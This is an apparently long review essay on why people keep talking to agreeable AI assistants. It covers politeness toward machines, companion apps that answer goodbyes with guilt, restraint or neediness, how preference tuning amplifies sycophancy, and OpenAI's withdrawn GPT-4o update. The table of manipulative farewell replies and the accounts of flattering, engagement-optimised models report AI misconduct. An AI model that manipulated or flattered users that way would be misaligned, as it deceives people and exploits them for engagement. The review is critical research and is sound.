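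People who often talk to machines may also develop habits for them that replace the ones they use with other people. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes this kind of learning, which extensions of the theory, such as Gambino, Fox and Ratan's *Building a Stronger CASA*, allow for. For example, someone who has shouted "stop" at a kitchen timer for ten years is used to interrupting a voice assistant, so their automatic response to one could be blunter than anything they would say to a friend.

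People do not show machines as much consideration as they show each other just because the machines look or move like social beings. *One size fits all?* reports that participants acted less considerately towards robots than people do towards other humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. However, *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a partial replication of an earlier experiment, found that a more human style of writing still increased social presence, although the effects were generally smaller than before.

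### Smart speakers and conformity

A desktop computer that displays text is a poor substitute for an assistant that talks. *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022) reports four laboratory experiments on smart speakers, with 407 participants in total, which found much more of the behaviour the theory predicts. In the politeness experiment (100 participants), people rated a speaker more favourably when they gave their opinion to the device itself rather than on a separate computer. In another (66 participants), people helped a speaker that had previously helped them, though the effect varied with their personality.

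Speech may make people polite to machines again. But rating a smart speaker on the device itself differs from rating it on a computer in more than which device collects the rating. If people have to say their rating aloud, they may be kinder because anyone nearby can hear it.

Schneider also tested conformity, which means changing an answer to match somebody else's. People conform because they trust the other party to know better or because disagreeing is uncomfortable, and only the second reason is social pressure. How much Schneider's 121 participants conformed depended on the combination of their own gender and the gender of the device's voice.

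The gender of a synthetic voice has no bearing on whether an answer is right, so people were evidently reacting to the speaker socially. But that doesn't prove they felt pressure, because the same combination of genders also affected how competent they thought the device was, and they may have followed voices they stereotyped as knowledgeable. The experiment is better evidence that people bring social assumptions to a talking device than that they are afraid to contradict one.

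### Saying goodbye to a companion

If politeness keeps people in a conversation, it should matter most when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied that moment in apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Most of the companies behind these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they profit when people stay.

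The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching past conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". They found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two more recent collections. So most people left without saying goodbye, which they would seldom do with a friend. The share with a goodbye rose above half in the longest conversations. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, but they searched every message, so long conversations also had more chances to contain a match.

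The researchers then sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side of the conversation. Five of the apps answered with some form of emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time on average, while the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send one of three scripted farewells. Jessie answered with one of six types of reply, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

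| Type of reply | What Jessie wrote, in outline | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | Take care, and have a peaceful day | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Hint of something to come | There is one more thing to say before you go | 97.8 | 3.60 |
| Restraint | Grabs your arm and says you are not going | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Pressure to respond | You are leaving without giving an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
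| Leaving too soon | We were only starting to get to know each other | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Neediness | I exist only for you, so please stay | 41.7 | 0.93 |

Every appeal kept people significantly longer than the ordinary goodbye. The hint of something to come worked best, with about six times as much extra time and 16 times as many messages, though it gained the app less than a minute and a half. The abstract's figure of "up to 14×" is much closer to the result for messages than to the one for time.

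None of the five appeals was agreeable. The ordinary goodbye was the only reply that accepted the person's wish to leave, and the people who received it left soonest. The experiment shows that a chatbot can keep people chatting by exploiting conversational habits, but not that agreement has this effect.

Participants also rated how much anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they felt when they read Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which tests whether a message raises a feeling and whether people who feel it more strongly then stay longer. Curiosity helped to explain all three measures of engagement (time, messages and words) after the appeal that hinted at something to come. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after every appeal, but not the extra time, perhaps because people stayed only long enough to object. Guilt and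 enjoyment did not help to explain any of the three measures.

A weakness of these ratings is that people gave them after the conversation ended. Staying to ask what Jessie wanted to say might be part of the reason someone later remembered being curious.

The evidence for politeness comes from 250 conversations in which the person wrote again after an appeal. Politeness was not among the feelings listed on the questionnaire. Two of the researchers read the conversations and judged that 42.8% of the people replied politely, 30.5% continued out of curiosity and 14.8% reacted negatively. A reply could belong to several categories, and 75.4% of people repeated that they wanted to leave. One person told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too".

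Polite replies were most common after the "leaving too soon" (55.3%) and neediness (54.2%) appeals, which added the least time to conversations. They were least common after the hint of something to come (22.4%), which added the most time. Everyone whose conversation the researchers read after that hint showed curiosity. The comparison is rough because the percentages cover only people who wrote again, whereas the times are averages for everyone. Still, it looks as though people who reply out of politeness send one more message, usually a second goodbye, while those who are curious keep talking.

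A follow-up with 1,160 people compared the hint of something to come with an ordinary goodbye after five or 15 minutes of chat. The hint worked equally well after both. This doesn't rule out that needier appeals create a stronger sense of obligation as people get to know the chatbot, because the hint relies on obligation less than the other appeals do.

Open pressure may also drive users away later. De Freitas and colleagues showed the exchanges to another 1,137 people and measured their intention to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 45.6 after a neutral goodbye, 70.0 after the needy reply and 73.8 after the restraining one. The hint of something to come scored 43.0, no different from neutral. However, these people had only read two lines of somebody else's chat.

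### Pressure from the researcher

Participants in a paid study are dealing with researchers as well as an assistant, and the researchers will read the transcript and approve the payment. Participants may work out what the researchers hope to see and behave accordingly (demand effects), or give answers that make themselves look good (social desirability). Either can look like engagement, because a person who keeps talking to be a good participant produces the same transcript as one who is enjoying the conversation.

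It helps to write the time a person stays as a sum,

*T* = *I* + *A* + *R*

where *I* is the time due to interest, *A* is the time due to pressure from the assistant and *R* is the time due to pressure from the researcher. If *R* is the same for everyone, it drops out when one compares the average times for two assistants. It is still part of each average, so a ten-minute conversation in a paid study doesn't show that people would talk for ten minutes at home.

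*R* doesn't cancel out if the assistant's behaviour changes what people think the researchers want. Just before Jessie's last reply, the instructions told participants to "wait for Jessie's response". Someone who then read that Jessie had one more thing to say could reasonably have thought the task was unfinished, whereas the ordinary goodbye gave no such hint. Conscientiousness may explain some of the 82-second difference between the two. De Freitas and colleagues did remove a financial motive for staying, because they paid participants for the extra minutes without telling them in advance.

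Survey researchers have long worried about humanlike machines. Tourangeau (2001) discussed whether a computer interface with humanlike features could make people shade their answers to look better, as they would with a human interviewer. Some researchers now want a little of this pressure, because it discourages careless answers. In *Talking Surveys*, Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2026) reasoned that a humanlike agent could make participants feel closer to the researchers and more accountable to them. They had 80 people in the United Kingdom answer follow-up questions from either a lifelike talking avatar or a text chatbot.

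People gave the avatar more detailed answers but were not significantly more satisfied with the experience. Feeling accountable could explain why they said more without liking it more, but so could speaking their answers, which takes less effort than typing.

### Confiding in a machine that doesn't judge

Many people turn to AI because it won't think less of them. If someone can admit to a chatbot that they have hidden a debt from their family, it seems odd that they would be too embarrassed to point out its mistakes.

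Experiments give this objection some support. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared how people behaved towards a computer and towards an interviewer they believed was human. Participants deferred more to the "human" and tried harder to engage or appease it, and the researchers concluded that the computer did not have the same social standing. However, fear of judgement may return as machines become more lifelike. Krajcovic and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and Broadbent, in which humanlike agents encouraged people to talk about themselves but discouraged them from sharing sensitive health information. Most of the participants were students and the agents followed fixed scripts, so people may respond differently to current assistants.

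Defenders of the social pressure explanation can reply that people may feel bound by good manners even when they don't fear judgement. A traveller may tell a stranger on a train about the end of a marriage without fearing the stranger's opinion, because the two will never meet again. The traveller may still find it hard to break off the conversation, because that feels rude. Some people were similarly courteous to Jessie, even while they objected to what it had written. One of the negative reactions that De Freitas and colleagues quote begins with an apology: "Sorry that's a little creepy".

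The reply works, but it narrows what social pressure can explain. Manners that people follow out of habit rather than fear take almost no effort to observe or drop. They can account for a "yeah", a "thank you" or a second goodbye. Social pressure could account for an hour of conversation only if disagreeing or leaving felt unpleasant enough to outweigh whatever else the person wanted to do. The goodbye experiment gives little sign of that after fifteen minutes' acquaintance, since guilt explained none of the extra time.

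## The case that training produces the effect

According to the training explanation, earlier users liked encouraging answers, so the assistant tells the woman with the coffee van that her timing is good. This explanation makes two claims, which rest on different evidence. The weaker claim is that preference tuning explains why assistants agree so much. The stronger claim is that tuning a model on approval or return visits will produce whatever behavior keeps people engaged, whether that is agreement, a joke or a question at the end of every answer.

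### From paired answers to an agreeable model

Preference tuning usually starts with raters choosing the better of two answers to a question. For example, if the question is about opening a coffee van in spring, a rater might choose between an assurance that it's a good time to start and a warning that low winter takings could put the van out of business. After collecting many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score answers so that the ones raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

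The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The chance that raters prefer one answer depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, and a gap of zero gives 50%. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

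The developer next adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. With no restraint, it could drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model, so the training includes a penalty for leaving the original model behind. It maximises

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the weight of the penalty. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires *r* − β · ln(tuned probability / original probability) to be the same for every answer, which rearranges to

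tuned probability ∝ original probability × e^(*r*/β)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when tuning makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for the procedure, and their β is the inverse of the one here.) In the coffee van example, tuning multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.20/β). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, so a model that agreed half the time before tuning agrees about 88% of the time afterwards. With β = 0.05, it is e⁴, or about 55, and the same model agrees about 98% of the time.

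| Agreement before tuning | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 7% | 36% |

When β is 1 and the model starts out equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, it ends up agreeing exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement. A smaller β, which means a lighter penalty, exaggerates their preference. A model that was nearly certain to correct the user changes much less, and Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification almost vanishes when the original model is confident whatever the user thinks. Tuning should therefore matter most for questions, probably including most of those about coffee vans, where the original model could have either agreed or disagreed.

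The example also assumes that all agreeing answers are equally good and that all corrections are equally good. Shapira and colleagues show that raters can favour agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours correction. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer 60% of the time when it is compared with any of nine corrections, but a tenth correction is so helpful that they choose it over agreement 99% of the time. If each correction is equally common, raters prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall. But the tenth correction scores so highly that even with β = 1, tuning would cut agreement from 50% to about 9%. So a slight preference for agreement doesn't have to produce a sycophantic model if the model sometimes writes a correction that people really like.

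### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether raters favour agreement. It analyses 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had collected to train its assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these labels to predict the raters' choices. It was right on 71.3% of unseen choices, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

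Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features of which answer raters preferred, though not always the most predictive. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the coffee van example is a realistic size for the preference. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no reasons. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human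 raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

The human raters in that test were not the people who held the misconceptions, so the answers were not flattering them. They could not look anything up, and some failed to notice that a well-written answer was wrong. Training can therefore reward agreement even when raters feel no trust, pressure or pleasure, because a false answer that agrees with the user can also look good to a rater.

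Later work finds a weaker and more uneven preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three sets of human choices. In the Anthropic dataset, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and in Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compare answers for a study of diverse values. A model graded how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. Its judgements matched human graders' about 92% of the time.

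The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more validating of the two than the less validating, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

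The overall figures are small partly because the two answers in many pairs were equally validating. When they differed, raters preferred the more validating answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference was often strongest when the user was right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence in the data that raters generally want flattery. They also warn that a model trained on many correct users may learn to associate agreement with reward, and then agree with users who are wrong too.

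Chatbot Arena voters nevertheless favoured validation most when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that people judging answers to their own questions would reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they share any mistake in the question. The contrast with Community Alignment fits this conjecture, although the two projects also differ in their questions and instructions. If the conjecture holds, it matters for commercial assistants, where users who click thumbs-up are always judging answers to their own messages.

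### How far optimisation enlarges the preference

The formula describes perfect training with unlimited data. To see what happens with real models, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The replies that went along with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

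They then optimised for the reward using best-of-*N*, in which a model writes *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A fully tuned version of the model was also more sycophantic than the version before reinforcement learning. The experiment supports the mechanism and also shows that the same training can make a model more honest on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

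Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results in Claude 2. During its reinforcement learning, the model gave increasingly biased feedback on work that users said they liked, and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used best-of-*N* with the same reward model, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference tuning can't be the whole explanation for agreeable assistants. The earlier stages of training, on ordinary text and on example answers, probably contributed.

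Developers now often replace human raters with a model that scores answers against written criteria, and those criteria can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for 20 qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, the researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, once with these rules and once with rules that favoured the opposite quality.

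After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the 20 qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposite qualities. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and 1.7 after 500, so training did amplify the effect in this experiment, but only a little. The jump in the worked example, from 50% to 88%, was far larger. The researchers had also picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, and qualities picked at random had effects in both directions.

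### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training for approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two public accounts, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become supportive but disingenuous.

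The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also used more recent training data and changed the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

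The company didn't publish the weights of its signals, but a made-up example shows how easily this can happen. In this example, the main signal scores an agreeing answer 0.10 below a correction, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 0.50 above. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the agreeing answer is 0.04 behind, and with β = 0.1, a model that started out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing about 40% of the time. If the ratings count for 30%, the agreeing answer is 0.08 ahead, and the same model would end up agreeing about 69% of the time, even though both signals still score the answers the same way.

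OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but others were more concerned with its tone and style. None of the pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because trial users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

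These accounts are unusually frank, but they don't isolate the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and doesn't describe any version of the update trained without the thumbs signal. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports more definitely that teams at the company blamed too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

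Memory may also have contributed, as OpenAI suspected it did in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a message that invited unwarranted agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. An assistant that remembers its user may therefore become more agreeable without further training.

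Users complained about the update almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it "has potential". The trial users' approval and the public's irritation do not necessarily conflict. Users may give a thumbs-up to one compliment but tire of them by the fiftieth, and a rating of a single reply cannot capture that change. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

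### Return visits and longer conversations

The stronger claim needs evidence that training or selection favours answers that keep people using the product, beyond those they rate highly. The most direct report is in the Times investigation, where Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that engineers made many candidate versions for the April update, narrowed them to a handful and gave those to some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's manner objected that HH was too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going, but the company released it.

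OpenAI's accounts partly support this. The company confirms that trial users liked the model, that its trials track "usage patterns", and that it launched the update against some testers' instincts. It doesn't mention return visits. The claim about return visits therefore depends on four unnamed people, with no published figures for how many more users returned or over how many days.

Even if the report is accurate, it can't show that people returned to HH because it was agreeable. HH also differed in its memory, its training data and perhaps its skill at science and coding, and any of these could bring people back. OpenAI's spokesperson defended return visits as a measure, saying they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The trial is evidence that a sycophantic version can also be one that people return to.

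The report also suggests how training could favour engagement without using return visits as a reward. Choosing the most popular of several finished models works like best-of-*N* applied to whole models instead of single answers. If flattery helps people return, the most flattering model will tend to be chosen, even though nobody trained any of them to retain users. Return rates would be hard to use as a reward for single answers, because whether someone returns tomorrow may depend on dozens of replies today.

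There is firmer evidence that a company can increase engagement by selecting replies for it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes a study on the Chai platform in which researchers trained a reward model on signs of engagement in users' conversations, then had the chatbot discard low-scoring replies. In randomised trials, conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. The study used entertainment chatbots built on a small and now very old model, and it doesn't show whether the selected replies were more agreeable. Still, it shows that this kind of selection affects what people do as well as what they say they like.

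Reports about GPT-4o's earlier development fit the same pattern. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, attributes much of the model's popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of answers that ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users evidently liked these versions for some other reason, which could have been agreement but also a clearer layout or a friendlier tone.

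Closing questions and offers are the other habit that users often notice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users complained that answers kept ending with phrases like "Would you like me to…", and some saw these as people-pleasing meant to prolong engagement. One person with health anxiety wrote that such offers made their spiral of anxiety worse.

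Reddit users can report what an assistant does but not why. Tuning could lead an assistant to end its answers with offers of further help even if nobody wanted longer conversations, because raters comparing two answers may find the one with an offer more helpful. The offers would still lengthen conversations, since a question invites a reply. Counting turns would treat that reply as engagement even if the user only said "no, thanks".

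Events after the April update suggest that a more agreeable model can win lasting loyalty from some people. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5, which validated users less, the default model. Some people complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests, partly over the successor's colder personality. By then 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, perhaps 100,000 people by the magazine's estimate.

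That figure is hard to interpret because most people use the app's default model. The protesters may be a small, unusually attached group, or the visible part of a larger group whose other members gradually left or got used to the change.

### Whether tuning only passes on what people want

A sceptic can object that none of this makes training a separate explanation. On this view, tuning only passes on a preference for agreement that people already had, so that preference, whatever produced it, must be the real explanation for their engagement.

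The objection is right about where the preference comes from, since training can only reward what raters chose or what a developer's criteria favoured. But that doesn't mean the result reflects what people want. In the worked example, raters preferred the correction 45% of the time, yet after tuning with β = 0.05 the model offered it only 2% of the time. The 45% could come from a large minority of people who wanted honest advice, or from everyone wanting it some of the time. The reward model captures only the average, so it can't distinguish the two.

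People's choices in the moment may also differ from their considered judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might be forming false beliefs or letting the assistant make their moral judgements or personal decisions. Even the most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with at least a moderate risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

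However, the ratings were lower than average where users had acted on the assistant's words and shown signs of regret. Some had sent messages it had written for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before sending such a message would still count as approval in training, and the regret would usually come too late to change that. People who go on believing something false may never feel any regret.

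These are correlations among people who chose to leave a rating, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to others. But they also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score on invented prompts. So what people approve of in the moment can still differ from what they approve of on reflection, even when a developer trains for more than popularity.

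Cases in which people clearly don't want to be corrected are harder to judge. The 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, against 14% from those who seemed open to it. Human raters had also favoured validation more strongly for users who seemed closed. The models' behaviour can be seen as respect for people's wishes or as a learned failure to correct those who most need it.

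### Attempts to train it out

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is inherent in training on positive preferences, so more data of the same kind would not help. When raters say only which answer is better, they combine many judgements into one choice, and agreement is a surface feature that still shows up in those choices.

Part of this is plausible. If most raters favour agreement for a given question, asking ten times as many will only confirm it. But current models' rates of inappropriate agreement vary too much for the problem to be unavoidable. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, 14 models given the same messages and no user profile had rates ranging from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models' developers presumably all used human preferences in training, so other choices must make a large difference.

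One option is to change the reward by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction that stops tuning from making a model more sycophantic. In the coffee van example, that amount is 0.20, exactly the raters' preference for agreement, and the model would go back to agreeing half the time. However, it is hard to know which beliefs are false, and hard to detect agreement reliably, since an answer can endorse a belief by leaving things out.

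Developers can also change the data, even if raters still prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often the users in a preference dataset are right, and rebalancing it so that the model doesn't learn to agree with users even when they are wrong. They also suggest withholding a user's profile when the task calls for a factual correction.

After the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials go well. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It has since let people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". This helps people who know they want candour, but it may do little for those who would pick the friendlier assistant and believe what it says.

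Outsiders can check only some of this. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, an article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that Raphaël Raux, a postdoctoral researcher there, thinks developers disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy and whether the adjustments help. Commercial pressure continues. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic.

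## The case that validation is enjoyable in itself

People can enjoy praise from someone whose judgement they don't trust. Suppose a retired singer has a friend who tells her after every amateur concert that she was superb. When she wants to know whether she went flat in the second half, she asks her old teacher, because the friend would praise any performance. She still looks forward to her weekly supper with the friend.

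A woman might keep visiting a friend who praises her singing because approval is pleasant and helps her keep thinking of herself as a singer, even if she doesn't rely on the friend's opinion of it and isn't going out of politeness. People may return to agreeable assistants for much the same reason.

Suppose the woman with the coffee van realises that her assistant approves of every plan. It would have approved of hers even if the plan were bad, so its approval is no evidence that the plan is good. If she wanted only information, she would have no reason to ask again. She might still ask at the end of a bad day, because the answer would cheer her up. Fogg and Nass's participants also felt better after praise they knew was unrelated to their work.

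The explanation still overlaps with trust, which includes believing that someone means well. The singer would enjoy the compliments less if she thought her friend was making fun of her.

### Pleasure and persuasion

An assistant that agrees with people usually gives them both approval and reasons to think they are right. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in three experiments with 3,285 people, who each had a short conversation with a chatbot.

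In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One version was instructed to validate the person's perspective, another to question it, and a third had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment (1,019 people) used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. The sycophantic chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme, by 2.68 percentage points, and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These shifts are small, and the chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

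Most people already think they are better than average, and after talking to a sycophantic chatbot they rated themselves even higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines* reports that people rated themselves lower on these traits after talking to a disagreeable chatbot.

The third experiment (1,183 people) bears most directly on enjoyment. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, and others only validated or disagreed. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme views than those who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation made the conversations enjoyable.

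This is good evidence that people can enjoy an assistant's approval without finding the assistant persuasive. It doesn't show that they enjoyed approval they distrusted, as the singer does. Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so many of them probably thought they were hearing a fair opinion. And because the preference was for validation over open challenge, people may have disliked being challenged more than they liked being validated.

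The work may still change in review. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, described it in January as a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and researchers were still citing it as a preprint in May.

### Feeling understood

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues cited it in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which reports five studies of personal advice. They compared a sycophantic assistant with one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, so their results depend less on people's dislike of being contradicted.

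They first asked 228 people to think of a situation they wanted advice on, and to rate how much they would value four kinds of support from either a person close to them or an AI. In the next study, 391 people discussed such a situation with one of the two assistants and rated the support they received. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | Valued more from a person than from an AI | Received more from the sycophantic assistant than from the neutral one |
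|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice, new perspectives) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The sycophantic assistant was therefore better at giving people what they usually want from friends, but no better at informing them. This is roughly what we would expect if people liked it for how it made them feel.

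In a separate study, 500 people each exchanged three turns with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, unlabeled and in random order, and then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third it would have received in an even split. The people who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

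People who pick an assistant for its understanding rather than its advice look more like the singer than somebody consulting an expert. However, the neutral assistant may have been unusually bad at showing understanding. Ibrahim and colleagues passed its replies through a second step that removed any validating or affirming language, which could have included ordinary acknowledgements, such as recognising that a quarrel had been upsetting. People might then have preferred the sycophantic assistant partly because it seemed to be listening. The three-turn conversations also allowed little more than a first impression.

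The longest of the five studies lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Those given an assistant had 12 conversations with it about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral assistant. A mediation analysis linked this difference to feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and being in a better mood, but not to greater certainty.

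These participants did not come to rate themselves more favourably against the average person (*d* = 0.06, *p* = 0.263), which is hard to reconcile with the boost that Rathje and colleagues found. That boost may fade soon after a conversation or depend on the topic, or the shorter experiments may have overestimated it. If validation pleases people by supporting their self-image, it can apparently do so for weeks without changing how they compare themselves with others.

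People don't always want to keep talking after a pleasant conversation. In another of the studies, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two assistants and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant were more likely to feel that they had already talked it through enough (*d* = 0.26). People who feel that way may also end their conversation with the assistant.

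### Users who recognise the flattery

The hardest test of this explanation is whether people keep coming back after they notice the flattery. Laboratory studies provide little evidence on this, but Noshin and colleagues found many people in the Reddit forum about ChatGPT who did keep coming back.

Some users recognised sycophancy from stock praise, such as a reply that opened by calling a routine question "beautiful". Others tested for it by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, or by pretending to be a different person, to see whether ChatGPT would go along. Some put the same question to another model, or asked it twice with a different slant and saw the answer reverse.

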